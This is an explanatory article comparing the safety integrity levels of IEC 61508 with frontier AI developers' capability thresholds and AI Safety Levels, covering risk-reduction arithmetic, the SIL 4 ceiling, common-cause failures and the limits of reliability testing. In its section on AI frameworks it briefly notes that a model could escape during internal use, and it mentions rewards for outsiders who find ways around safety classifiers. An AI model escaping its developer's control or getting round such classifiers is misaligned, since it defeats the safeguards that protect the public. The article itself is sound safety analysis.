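# The SIL 4 ceiling and undefined upper AI safety levels

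## What safety integrity levels and AI safety levels grade

IEC 61508 is an international standard for safety systems that rely on electronics or software, such as the emergency shutdown of a chemical plant or the signalling on a railway. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) first published it in 1998. It grades the reliability of safety functions on four safety integrity levels, from SIL 1 to SIL 4, the highest. Since 2023, developers of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) have drawn up their own graded scales, and several have named upper levels without settling which safeguards those levels require. Both kinds of scale have a few numbered levels with stricter requirements at each step, but they grade different things. Most of the vocabulary for explaining the difference comes from the older field of safety systems.

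The current edition of IEC 61508 dates from 2010. Voting on the new edition of Part 5, one of the standard's seven parts, closes on 13 November 2026, according to Genorma's catalogue entry *IEC 61508-5 ED3*. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* page lists early 2027 as the likely publication date for the new edition of the standard. The draft definitions in IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025) include artificial intelligence, as a class of software technology.

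### A pressure vessel and its shut-off valve

A hazard is a source of possible harm, whatever protection exists against it. *Functional safety* (Lundteigen, 2026), a set of lecture notes from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, gives the example of a vessel that separates gas from liquid. The mixture flowing in is explosive if it escapes into the air. An ordinary control system regulates the pressure by adjusting a valve on the outlet. If that valve closes by mistake, the mixture keeps flowing in, the pressure rises and the vessel may burst. The hazard is the explosive mixture under pressure, while the faulty valve is only a trigger.

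Risk takes into account how often the harm happens and how bad it is. Lundteigen multiplies the frequency of an event by its consequences, which form a range because an overpressure may end in a small leak or in an explosion. Suppose the outlet valve closes by mistake once a year. That frequency describes the vessel and its control system with nothing else in place, which is the starting point IEC 61508 calls for. Johnson notes in *IEC 61508 (Definitions)* that analysts should assess the risk from the equipment independently of the countermeasures.

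Tolerable risk is the level of risk that a society or regulator accepts in a given context, not a calculated value. The standard's definition refers to "the current values of society", and Lundteigen notes that such limits are hard to set, because any limit above zero implies that some deaths are acceptable, if only rarely. Offshore oil and gas operators often work to a limit of once in 10,000 years for losing a main safety feature of a platform, such as its escape routes or control room. The vessel example uses a limit of one overpressure accident in 1,000 years.

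The unprotected vessel would reach that point once a year, so protection has to make the accident 1,000 times rarer. Part of that reduction comes from a safety function, which is an action by a protective system that brings about or keeps a safe state. In this case, a sensor detects high pressure, a controller interprets the signal, and a shut-off valve closes the inlet. The function fails if any of these steps fails. Lundteigen credits it with making the accident 100 times rarer. A mechanical relief valve, which vents the vessel when the pressure gets too high, makes it another 10 times rarer, for the required total of 1,000.

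The multiplication is valid only if the two protections fail independently. A common-cause failure, in which one cause disables several protections at once, would make it invalid. IEC 61511 (IEC, 2003), the process-industry standard built on IEC 61508, gives an example that fits this vessel well: designers should ask whether the plugging that blocks a relief valve could also block the sensors.

Only the shut-off function gets a SIL. The relief valve falls outside the standard because it has no electronics, however much the plant depends on it. Passive protection is also outside the standard. IEC (2004), a basic guide to the standard, gives the example of protecting an electric motor from overheating. A thermal sensor that cuts the power is a safety function, but insulation that withstands the heat is not, even though it deals with the same hazard.

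### The four safety integrity levels

IEC 61508 uses two measures of reliability because some safety functions sit idle for years while others work all the time. For functions that face less than one demand a year on average, it uses the probability of failure on demand (PFD), which is the average chance that the function fails when needed. For those that face more frequent demands or run continuously as part of normal operation, it uses the rate of dangerous failures per hour.

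| Level | PFD (rare demands) | Risk reduction factor | Dangerous failures per hour (frequent or continuous use) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10,000 to 100,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 1,000 to 10,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 100 to 1,000 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10 to 100 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |

The third column is the second one turned upside down. The risk reduction factor is one divided by the PFD, and it states how many times rarer the harmful event becomes because of the safety function. The reasoning takes one step. Accidents happen when a demand arrives and the function fails, so the accident rate equals the demand rate multiplied by the PFD:

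accident rate = demand rate × PFD

risk reduction factor = demand rate ÷ accident rate = 1 ÷ PFD

Lundteigen gives the example of a function with a PFD of 0.005, which lies in the SIL 2 band. The function may fail at most once in 200 demands. With one demand a year, there would be one accident in 200 years, so the risk reduction factor is 200.

Hourly rates look far smaller than PFDs mostly because an hour is short. A year has 8,760 hours, so a rate of 10⁻⁸ per hour, the weak end of SIL 4, means one dangerous failure in about 11,400 years of continuous operation. At the strong end, it is one in about 114,000 years.

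Designers can often choose how to divide the reduction they need. In another of Lundteigen's examples, a tank would exceed its design pressure once in five years, but the limit is once in 10,000 years, so the frequency must fall by a factor of 2,000. A single function with a PFD of 0.0005, which is SIL 3, could provide the whole reduction. Alternatively, a SIL 2 function with a PFD of 0.01 could be combined with another kind of protection that fails one time in twenty, since 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005.

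Layers of protection analysis is a common way to account for the several causes an accident can have. Analysts multiply the frequency of each cause by the failure probability of every protection against it, then add the results. In Lundteigen's worked example, the total for the separator was one explosion risk event in 833 years, which exceeded the limit of one in 10,000 years. Adding a function that opens the vessel to the flare system, with a PFD of 0.05, reduced the frequency to one in 16,667 years, so the new function needed no more than SIL 1.

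To qualify for a SIL, a function must meet more than a PFD target. The PFD calculation leaves out some kinds of failure, especially systematic failures, which come from mistakes in specification, design or software rather than random wear. Engineers can estimate from records of other springs how fast a valve spring weakens, but a wrong line of code has no such rate and fails every time the triggering conditions recur. IEC concedes in the process-industry standard that, on current knowledge, engineers can assess many systematic causes only qualitatively. Each SIL therefore also sets requirements for hardware architecture, software development, working procedures and tools, which get stricter at each higher level.

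The table has no SIL for a risk reduction factor below 10 or above 100,000. IEC lets plants claim a factor below 10 for an ordinary control system that does not conform to the standards. A designer who needs a factor above 100,000 has to look beyond a single safety function.

### How frontier AI frameworks work

A frontier AI framework is a developer's own policy for judging and limiting the risks of its models. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) reports that 16 companies had promised to publish one before an international AI summit in 2025; Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Magic had already done so. The frameworks of that time shared a basic design, in which the developer names dangerous capabilities, sets thresholds for them, explains how it will test for them and outlines what it will do when a model crosses a threshold.

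A capability threshold is an ability that calls for stronger safeguards once an AI model has it. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, includes one threshold for chemical and biological weapons and another for automated research. A model crosses the first if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use a weapon capable of catastrophic damage. It crosses the second if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. A doubling in the pace of AI progress would also count if automated research plausibly accounts for much of it.

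The threshold is then tied to a safeguard standard, which states protections or the results that protections must achieve. For the weapons threshold, Anthropic's plan includes classifiers, separate programs that screen the model's inputs and outputs. It also includes controls on which trusted users may bypass the classifiers, rewards for outsiders who find ways around them, and security measures that make the model harder to steal. For the industry as a whole, the same policy recommends a result: a developer should be able to argue strongly that using or stealing the model will not make individuals and small teams significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm.

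Thresholds and safeguards matter because they affect decisions, mainly whether to train a model further and whether to release it. In the first version of its policy, Anthropic (2023) distinguished the risk of deploying a model from the risk of possessing it, since a model could be stolen or escape during internal use. The policy therefore required some measures before further training and others before release. Anthropic also committed to pause whenever its ability to build models exceeded its ability to protect them. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still included a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate measures. The 2026 policy makes the commitment to delay depend on what competitors do, though Anthropic adds that it would strongly consider pausing in other cases.

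Eadicicco (2026) reported for CNN, in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, that Anthropic had stopped the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development. The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the pause in an essay on 30 November 2026.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It has to show that the risk is acceptable, and a list of completed tests or procedures is not enough to do that.

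### AI Safety Levels

AI Safety Level (ASL) is Anthropic's term for a grade of safeguards, modelled loosely on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous biological materials. In 2023, ASL-1 covered systems that obviously pose no risk of catastrophe, such as a program that only plays chess. Claude 2, then Anthropic's current model, was classed as ASL-2. ASL-3 covered models that would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse or that showed low-level autonomy.

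Those descriptions are of models, but the 2023 policy defines "ASL-N" in a footnote as primarily a set of safety measures. The footnote adds that calling a model "ASL-3" is a useful shorthand when its capabilities merit ASL-3 measures. The same label therefore referred to both the danger and the protection against it. Anthropic dropped this double use in October 2024, when it introduced capability thresholds as a separate concept and kept "ASL" for safeguards alone. The 2026 policy narrows the term further, to the protections around existing models.

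### Protection needed and danger present

Analysts assign a SIL after they identify the hazard, estimate the risk without protection, compare it with the tolerable risk, and divide the necessary reduction among the available protections. The SIL grades the share of that reduction assigned to one function, so it can change while the hazard stays the same. If Lundteigen's vessel had no relief valve, for example, the shut-off function would have to supply the whole risk reduction factor of 1,000 alone. Its requirement would rise from SIL 2 to SIL 3 under her practice of choosing the stricter level at a boundary, even though the vessel would hold the same mixture at the same pressure.

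IEC's basic guide gives the example of a machine with a hinged cover over a rotating blade. Lifting the cover by 5 millimetres must stop the blade within one second. How reliable this function must be depends on whether a failure would bruise a hand or amputate it, and on whether someone lifts the cover many times a day or less than once a month. Two identical machines could need different SILs because their owners clean them on different schedules. Strictly, it makes no sense to call a hazard or a plant "SIL 3".

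Unlike a safety integrity level, a capability threshold grades the source of the hazard by describing what a model could do. Anthropic's 2023 description of ASL-2 models listed what they might provide "in absence of safeguards", which is close to the plant engineer's rule of assessing risk before countermeasures. But the grade also depended on conditions outside the model. Anthropic measured the added risk against what search engines and textbooks already offered, and it allowed that a model might drop from ASL-3 to ASL-2 if society's defences against biological or cyber attack improved. It did not allow a model to drop because rival companies had released equally dangerous ones.

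An ASL in its later sense is more like a SIL, since both grade protection. But a SIL applies to a single function, such as closing one inlet valve, and has a range of failure probabilities attached, while an ASL covers a whole package of measures around a model that people may use for almost anything. The 2023 table gives no failure probabilities for those measures. It also gives no figure for tolerable risk, the quantity from which a plant engineer works backwards. Buhl and colleagues include such a figure in their sketch of a safety case, purely as an illustration. They count a system as unacceptable if it has a chance of one in ten million or more, per year, of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people.

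Because "ASL" has two meanings, a level is undefined if a framework names or implies it without giving its threshold, its safeguard standard, or both. A developer needs the threshold to tell when a model has reached the level and the safeguard standard to know what to do then. In its 2023 table, Anthropic promised to define the capabilities and warning signs for ASL-4 later and put three dots in the row for "ASL-5+".

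## What IEC 61508 requires at SIL 4 and beyond

SIL 4 is the highest level in IEC 61508, with no undefined tier above it. The standard limits how low a failure probability a designer may claim for one safety function, and the 2010 edition adds a procedure that designers must follow before accepting a SIL 4 function. Both rules concern how much risk reduction a designer credits to a single function built from electronics or software. Designers can reduce total risk well beyond what one function may be credited with by adding other kinds of protection or making the plant less dangerous, and neither rule forbids an activity because its unprotected risk is high.

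### The two lower bounds

The introduction to Part 1 of the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 limits how low a designer may set a target failure measure. For a function that faces rare demands, the lowest target is a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 10⁻⁵, or one failure in 100,000 demands. For a function that faces frequent demands or runs continuously, the lowest target is 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures per hour, or one in a billion hours. These figures are also the lower limits of the SIL 4 bands. A designer who calculates that a function needs a PFD of 10⁻⁶ therefore cannot specify "SIL 5" or SIL 4 with a target of 10⁻⁶.

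The bound applies to a function that a single safety system carries out, even if that system has several channels, or paths from sensor to valve. A shut-off system with three voting pressure sensors, two controllers and two valves in series can still be one system. Duplicating parts inside it helps the designer reach 10⁻⁵ but does not justify a target below that.

IEC explains in a one-sentence note that the limits represent what relatively complex systems, such as programmable ones, can achieve "at the present time", and that designers may be able to do better with simple systems. The bound is therefore a judgement about the state of a technology, and does not depend on how much risk society tolerates or how much protection a particular plant needs.

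The wording leaves room for better technology, but the figures did not change between the first two editions. IEC (1997), a draft of the first edition, has the same two numbers and almost the same note. The scope shifted slightly, from a whole safety system in the draft to a function within one in the 2010 text. The older wording also describes a limit on the failure measures "that can be claimed". IEC marks this phrase in its comparison of the two editions, and it no longer appears in the 2010 introduction.

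Reliability calculations can check only the hardware side of the target and leave out systematic failures. Under the standard's 2010 introduction, a designer can still claim to have met the target if the function satisfies all the standard's requirements. A claimed PFD of 10⁻⁵ at SIL 4 therefore rests partly on calculation and partly on having followed methods that industry has found to work.

The 1997 draft sets out one more step for functions that must run for a fixed period without repair. The designer divides the allowed probability of failure by the mission length in hours. If a function may have a one-in-a-million chance of failing during 1,000 hours, the target is 10⁻⁶ ÷ 1,000 = 10⁻⁹ per hour, which is exactly the bound. With the same allowance over 10,000 hours, the target would be 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, which is below the bound, so no single function could be assigned that target.

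### Accepting a SIL 4 function

If a calculation shows that a safety function needs SIL 4, clause 7.6.2 of the 2010 edition requires the designer to reconsider the application before building the function. The designer must consider whether another safety system, or protection that does not rely on electronics, could supply part of the risk reduction, and whether a change could make the accident less severe or less likely. If either is possible, the function needs to provide less risk reduction and may no longer need SIL 4.

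If the designer still decides on SIL 4 after this review, the clause requires a further, quantitative risk assessment. The assessment has to include common-cause failures between the SIL 4 system and any other safety systems, and between the SIL 4 system and any equipment whose failure would place a demand on it. For example, one fault in Lundteigen's pressure vessel might both close the outlet valve and disable the shut-off function, which would then be unavailable when it was needed.

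The first edition took a different approach to SIL 4. The 1997 draft allowed a design to rely on a single SIL 4 system if analysis and testing explicitly demonstrated that the system met its target. It also allowed this if there was extensive operating experience with the components, in a similar environment and in a system of comparable complexity, and enough relevant data on hardware failures to support the claimed figure. The 2010 procedure starts with the need for the system rather than the evidence for it. A designer can sometimes remove that need more easily than prove that the system is good enough.

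When one system carries functions at different levels, IEC 61508 requires the parts they share to meet the requirements of the highest level, unless the designer can show that the functions are sufficiently independent. If a designer adds one SIL 4 function to a controller that runs twenty SIL 1 functions and can't show this independence, the shared hardware and software must meet SIL 4 requirements.

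The 2010 rules stay in force until IEC publishes the third edition, which went out for vote in 2025. It won't be certain whether the new edition keeps those rules until the final text is published.

### Stricter rules for process plants

Chemical plants and refineries usually work to IEC 61511, which discourages SIL 4 more strongly. Its first edition (IEC, 2003) forbids any function above SIL 4 and describes applications that need even one SIL 4 function as rare in the process industry. Designers must avoid such applications where reasonably practicable. The stated reason is that SIL 4 performance is difficult to achieve and then maintain throughout the life of the system. Lundteigen puts the operating phase at ten to thirty years, sometimes more, so a shut-off valve has to keep meeting its target for that long despite wear, repairs and modifications.

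When the analysis calls for SIL 4, the 2003 text requires designers to consider making the process inherently safer or adding layers of protection. If the SIL 4 function is still needed, it requires the same evidence as in the 1997 draft of IEC 61508, either an explicit demonstration or a track record with data. The 2003 text applies this condition to every SIL 4 function, not only to one that stands alone.

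In a note in the same edition, IEC says that several systems at lower levels can together meet the need for a higher one, and gives the example of a SIL 2 and a SIL 1 system in place of a SIL 3 function. The arithmetic works on paper, since their minimum risk reduction factors multiply to 100 × 10 = 1,000, the bottom of the SIL 3 band. Two SIL 3 functions would likewise give a factor of at least a million, ten times what the bound allows for one function, without any SIL 4 equipment.

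The second edition of IEC 61511, from 2016, limits this arithmetic. Control Global's *Latest IEC 61511 second edition updates* (2018) reports that claims of risk reduction above a factor of 10,000, where SIL 4 begins, now need a quantitative justification, and that designers must check multiple safeguards for common causes of failure. The threshold applies to the combined total for the instrumented systems and any credit for the ordinary control system, so splitting one SIL 4 function into two smaller ones no longer avoids the extra work. The designer must first reconsider the process, then look for ways to spread the reduction over independent layers, and finally confirm the result with a quantitative assessment. Mechanical protection such as a relief valve does not count towards the 10,000, so adding it is one way to stay below the threshold.

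In 2020, IEC published a separate technical report, TR 61511-4, to explain the reasons for the changes and correct common misreadings. One section covers claims of total risk reduction above 10,000. The change separates how much risk reduction a designer may claim for one function from how much they may claim for a group, a distinction that the bound in IEC 61508 does not make. A designer may not claim a probability of failure on demand below 10⁻⁵ for a single function, however good its design, but may claim more risk reduction for a group of functions if they justify the figure for the group.

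Engineers who apply these standards have another reason to distrust a high SIL. Foord, Gulland and Howard (2011), in *Ten Years of IEC 61508; Has It Made Any Difference?*, complain that too few people recognise that a SIL 3 or SIL 4 requirement may be a symptom of a process that lacks inherent safety. One company they worked with had significant leaks on each of its oil pipelines every year and was surprised to hear that the answer was not better leak detection. Another project had planned elaborate measures against toxic releases of fuel gas containing hydrogen sulphide, when it could have removed the hydrogen sulphide. In both cases the owner could have reduced the danger at its source instead of using more reliable electronics to deal with it. IEC's basic guide likewise treats functional safety as just one method of dealing with hazards and gives primary importance to measures such as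 inherent safety through design.

Some industries go further and exclude SIL 4. Lundteigen reports that they consider it unrealistic to build and operate a function at that level. She says a PFD below 10⁻⁵ is generally assumed to be unachievable, so a designer faced with that requirement has to redesign.

### Railways, where SIL 4 is common

Railway signalling is the main exception. Many of its safety functions meet SIL 4, which Lundteigen explains by noting that some industries have few other systems to which they can assign risk reduction. If a chemical plant's shut-off function fails, a relief valve, a flare and a thick wall can still provide protection. If a signalling system shows a clear line when another train is standing on it, much less protection remains. Signalling also operates continuously, so the hourly bound applies.

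That bound applies to each function separately, so the risk of a dangerous failure adds up across a large system. A network with 10,000 signalling functions, each failing dangerously at 10⁻⁹ per hour, would have a dangerous failure about once every eleven years. An operator who wanted fewer failures across the network could easily arrive at a target for each function that is stricter than SIL 4.

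European railways have their own safety standard, EN 50129, which IEC also publishes as IEC 62425. The 2003 edition of EN 50129 grades functions by their tolerable rate of dangerous failure, and its SIL 4 band ends at 10⁻⁹ per hour, as in IEC 61508. If a function has a stricter target and engineers can divide it into independent sub-functions, they share the target among these and give each its own SIL. If they cannot divide it, they must apply at least the measures for SIL 4 and combine the function with other technical or operational measures until the whole arrangement meets the target. A lower speed limit would be one such operational measure.

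The railway industry, which depends most on SIL 4, has not added a SIL 5. A railway risk analysis can legitimately produce a target of 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, but the extra factor of ten has to come from measures outside the single function.

### A plant that needs more than SIL 4

A worked example shows how the need can exceed the bound and come back below it. Suppose a plant has a vessel whose pressure rises dangerously once a year, and a rupture would be bad enough that society tolerates it only once in 10 million years. The required PFD is the tolerable accident rate divided by the demand rate:

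PFD = 10⁻⁷ per year ÷ 1 per year = 10⁻⁷

The function could fail only once in 10 million demands, which is 100 times stricter than the bound. One demand a year is the dividing line between the two measures: Primatech's *Changes in the second edition of IEC 61511* (2017) counts it as low demand, while Lundteigen's definition makes it high demand. The design is also out of range under the high-demand measure, because an accident rate of 10⁻⁷ per year is about 1.1 × 10⁻¹¹ per hour, some 88 times stricter than the hourly bound of 10⁻⁹.

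Suppose the engineers then find out why the pressure rises and change the plant so that it happens only once a century. The tolerable accident rate stays the same, but the function has a hundred times fewer occasions to fail:

PFD = 10⁻⁷ per year ÷ 10⁻² per year = 10⁻⁵

This is the strictest target IEC 61508 permits. The design now only just complies, and the duty to reconsider a SIL 4 function applies.

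The engineers therefore look at the severity of the accident. They cut the inventory, meaning the amount of dangerous material in the vessel, until a rupture would do so much less harm that society would tolerate one in 100,000 years:

PFD = 10⁻⁵ per year ÷ 10⁻² per year = 10⁻³

| Design | Dangerous demands | Tolerable accident rate | Required PFD | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original plant | One a year | One in 10 million years | 10⁻⁷ | Beyond SIL 4 |
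| Fewer demands | One a century | One in 10 million years | 10⁻⁵ | SIL 4, on the bound |
| Fewer demands and smaller inventory | One a century | One in 100,000 years | 10⁻³ | Boundary of SIL 2 and SIL 3 |

The required PFD is now 10,000 times easier to meet because of changes outside the safety function. Many plants could build a safety function that meets the numbers in the last row.

Each change needs its own justification. IEC 61508 does not let process engineers assume that a control system not built to the standard has a dangerous failure rate below 10⁻⁵ per hour, or about one failure in eleven years. If control system failures cause the pressure to rise, the engineers cannot claim one demand a century just by buying a better controller. They would have to build the control system to the standard, and a rate of one dangerous failure a century falls in the SIL 1 band for continuous operation.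 Alternatively, they could alter the plant so that a control failure no longer raises the pressure, for example by making it physically impossible for the outlet valve to close completely.

The smaller inventory also has to substantially reduce the harm an accident would cause. Halving the contents of a vessel does not justify a tolerable rate a hundred times higher if the remaining half could still kill everyone nearby. The example assumes a large drop in harm, which an analyst would have to support by calculating the effects of the blast, fire or toxic cloud.

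If neither change were possible, the owner of the original plant could still try to reach 10⁻⁷ by combining several protections, since the bound applies to each function separately. In the 1997 draft, IEC states that two or more safety systems may achieve better figures than those in the SIL tables if they are independent enough. If the combination still falls short, the objection to running the plant is that it exceeds its tolerable risk, not that the SIL scale stops at SIL 4.

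### How shared failures limit added layers

Suppose the owner installs two shut-off functions, either of which can prevent the rupture, and each has a PFD of 0.0005. That is good SIL 3 performance. If the two fail independently, the chance that both fail on the same demand is the product:

0.0005 × 0.0005 = 0.00000025

The pair would fail once in 4 million demands. That is still 2.5 times too often for the original plant, but 40 times less often than the best permitted target for one function.

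Now suppose that 2% of each function's failures come from causes that disable both. They might have sensors from the same faulty batch, or a technician might set both wrongly on the same day. A shared failure defeats the pair in one step, so it enters the sum once and not as a product. Only the other 98% have to coincide by chance. Writing *p* for the PFD of each function and *β* (beta) for the shared fraction gives:

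PFD of the pair = *βp* + ((1 − *β*)*p*)²

With *p* = 0.0005 and *β* = 0.02, shared causes contribute 0.02 × 0.0005 = 0.00001. Coincident independent failures contribute 0.00049 × 0.00049, or about 0.00000024. The total is about 0.0000102, which is 41 times the figure for independent functions. Shared causes account for nearly 98% of that total.

| Share of failures common to both functions | PFD of the pair | Risk reduction factor |
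|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.00000025 | 4,000,000 |
| 0.1% | 0.00000075 | 1,300,000 |
| 1% | 0.0000052 | 190,000 |
| 2% | 0.0000102 | 98,000 |
| 10% | 0.0000502 | 20,000 |

The first function alone makes the accident 2,000 times rarer. At 2%, adding the second makes it another 49 times rarer, whereas an independent second function would have made it another 2,000 times rarer. Together, the two functions provide about as much risk reduction as the bound allows for a single SIL 4 function. In the original plant, with its yearly demand, the accident would happen about once in 98,000 years instead of once in 10 million.

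Better components alone do not solve the problem. If each function had a PFD of 0.0001, the most reliable end of SIL 3, the pair could meet the original target of 10⁻⁷ only if fewer than one failure in 1,000 came from a shared cause. Adding a third function of the same kind also helps little in this model. The probability of independent failures coinciding almost vanishes, but the probability of a shared-cause failure stays at 0.00001, because the model assumes that a shared cause disables every function it affects.

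That assumption can be too pessimistic, since a cause may disable two of three functions and leave the third working. Foord and colleagues note that the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 added another method, called a shock model, for this reason. It gives less conservative results than the beta calculation where triple or quadruple failures matter. The 2% in the example is an assumption chosen to show the effect. Engineers have to estimate the share for a real system, and Part 6 of the standard provides a method (IEC, 2010).

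The method covers common-cause failures in hardware, but software is harder to fit into the formula. If two functions run the same faulty code, the shared fraction of failures from that code is close to 100%, and the second function adds almost no protection against them.

Designers reduce the shared fraction mainly by making the layers different. IEC requires process engineers to consider the independence, diversity and physical separation of their protection layers. A relief valve is a good partner for an electronic function because no software error can affect it, but it is less reliable than the example requires. Foord and colleagues observe that it is difficult to get more than SIL 2 performance from a relief valve, so its PFD would be 0.001 at best. An owner who wants a second layer with a PFD of 0.0005 will probably have to choose another electronic function, which is more likely to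 share causes of failure with the first.

Analysts set the SIL requirements early in a project, possibly before anyone has designed the protection, so they may not know which parts the layers will share. IEC therefore requires engineers to reconsider the requirements once the design exists. A target that two layers seemed to meet comfortably may require more protection if both turn out to use the same pressure sensor.

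The same reasoning applies to a plant with one safety function, because the cause of the demand may also disable the protection. The improved plant in the last row of the first table has one demand a century and a function whose PFD is 0.001. If one demand in twenty came from a fault in a type of sensor that the control system and the shut-off function both use, and the fault disabled both, the function would fail on about 5% of demands instead of 0.1%. The accident would then happen about once in 2,000 years, while the tolerable rate was once in 100,000. The calculated PFD would still be 0.001 if the calculation treated demands and failures as independent, because it would leave out the shared fault.

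## Why the scale stops: limits on what can be demonstrated

A claim limit is the greatest reliability that the available evidence allows anyone to credit to a safeguard. The safeguard may be more reliable than that, but nobody can safely count on the extra reliability. IEC's lower bound of 10⁻⁵ works as a claim limit for single functions, although its note is about what complex systems can achieve, not what engineers can demonstrate about them.

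The UK Ministry of Defence used "claim limit" as a formal term in its Defence Standard 00-56 of 1996. Redmill's *Understanding the Use, Misuse and Abuse of Safety Integrity Levels* explains that the standard set a qualitative limit for each SIL, which applied however reliable people thought the function was. A designer could not claim that a SIL 4 function made failure any rarer than "remote", so if a catastrophic accident had to become "improbable", the design needed a second function.

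Claim limits exist because testing takes too long, design mistakes do not cause failures the way wear does, and the argument from the evidence to the claim may itself be wrong.

### How much testing a claim needs

Suppose engineers present a shut-off function with *n* realistic demands, each independent of the others. If its PFD is *p*, the chance that it passes them all is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To be 99% confident that the PFD is below a target, they need so many demands that a function exactly at the target would pass them all only 1% of the time:

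(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.01

*n* ≈ 4.6 ÷ *p*

The 4.6 is the natural logarithm of 100. In *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, Ladkin and Littlewood (2015) give 46,000 failure-free demands for a PFD of one in 10,000, and the same formula gives 460,000 for one in 100,000. At 95% confidence, the figures fall to 30,000 and 300,000. The last column below assumes a test rig that runs one realistic demand every ten minutes, day and night.

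| Target PFD | Place on the scale | Failure-free demands for 99% confidence | Time on the rig |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | SIL 2 begins | 460 | 3 days |
| 10⁻³ | SIL 3 begins | 4,600 | 1 month |
| 10⁻⁴ | SIL 4 begins | 46,000 | 10 months |
| 10⁻⁵ | SIL 4 ends | 460,000 | 9 years |
| 10⁻⁶ | Beyond SIL 4 | 4,600,000 | 87 years |

One failure invalidates the run. The engineers have to find and correct the fault, which leaves them with a different program, and the correction may have introduced a new fault.

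Ladkin and Littlewood also insist that the formula applies only if the testers detect every failure and the mix of inputs in the tests is identical to the mix in service. They give the example of software with a maintenance mode that a particular combination of inputs switches on. If that combination never appears in the service records but occasionally occurs in a new installation, the software will stop doing its critical job each time, and nobody could have foreseen this from the records.

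For functions that run continuously, the test times are much longer. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, considers a system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Its average time to failure would be ten billion hours, so engineers testing one copy would expect to wait 1.14 million years for the first failure. With ten copies they would expect to wait about 114,000 years, and with 10,000 copies, 114 years. Butler and Finelli say that the cost of such systems rarely allows more than ten copies. A single failure would also be too little data for a satisfactory estimate.

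Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar result with Bayesian statistics, which treat a probability as a strength of belief and revise it as evidence comes in. They imagined an observer with no prior opinion about a program who then watches it run for *t₀* hours without failure. The observer's probability that it will run for another *t* hours should be:

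*t₀* ÷ (*t₀* + *t*)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, a system has an even chance of running another 1,000 without one. For an even chance of a billion failure-free hours, the observer must first see a billion. Someone who wants an even chance of a million hours but will test for only 1,000 must more or less believe before testing that the system will run for a million hours without failing.

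Extrapolating from test results can also require impractically long testing. Programs usually improve as testers remove faults, and a reliability growth model fits a curve to that improvement and extends it. Butler and Finelli applied such a model to published data from six programs. In one of them, the chance of failure per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 over the first six corrections. On the fitted curve, the program would need 23 corrections to meet the ten-hour target at ten inputs a second, and finding the 23rd fault alone would take 340,000 years of testing in real time. For the other five programs, finding the last fault that had to be corrected would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

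Littlewood and Strigini explain why reliability improves more slowly as testing continues. Testers first find the faults that cause frequent failures, so later corrections take longer to reach and improve reliability less. In their example of a command and control system, nearly twelve times as much testing increased the average time to failure less than fourfold. They also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of operation.

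Test time depends heavily on how often the system has to act. Butler and Finelli calculated that their 1.14 million years of testing would fall to 16 days for a system that received one input a month, if each test took a tenth of a second. They doubted that real systems with such infrequent inputs could be tested so fast, but the calculation shows why a function with rare demands is easier to assess. An emergency shut-off can be put through centuries' worth of demands on a test rig within months. Flight-control software, which may handle ten inputs a second in service, has no idle time for a test to skip.

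In their retrospective *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accept that cheap computing now lets engineers simulate very long tests. They add that other doubts then matter more, such as whether the test equipment works correctly and whether the program that checks the results can be trusted.

### Mistakes that copies share

Engineers can calculate a very low failure rate for hardware without testing it for centuries, by combining the known wear-out rates of its parts. Systematic failures, including all software faults, have no such rates to combine.

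Probability still applies to software, because nobody knows which inputs will trigger a fault or when they will arrive. But software engineers lack the usual safety margins. A steel beam that holds five times its working load will almost certainly hold the working load, since its behaviour changes smoothly as the load rises. A program can handle one number correctly and fail on the next, and Littlewood and Strigini point out that software generally has no measure of stress comparable to load.

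Redundancy, the usual remedy for unreliable hardware, does little against a fault present in every copy. Designers therefore sometimes ask separate teams to write different programs from the same specification, and use the majority output. Butler and Finelli considered three versions that each fail with probability p of one in a million per execution. The majority vote fails when at least two versions fail on the same input. If the versions fail independently, the chance of this is about 3p², or three in a trillion. At one execution a second, the system would fail about 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ times an hour, which is close to SIL 4. Without the assumption of independence, the chance of failure in an hour could be anything from zero to about one in a hundred.

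Knight and Leveson, whose experiment Butler and Finelli describe, tested the assumption that separately written versions of a program fail independently. They ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. On average, a version failed on 0.07% of the inputs. The versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and Knight and Leveson rejected the independence model at 99% confidence. One explanation is that some inputs are hard for every team, so when one version fails, another is more likely to fail too, even if the teams never met. Using different versions did make the systems in such experiments more reliable, but by much less than expected from multiplying the versions' failure probabilities.

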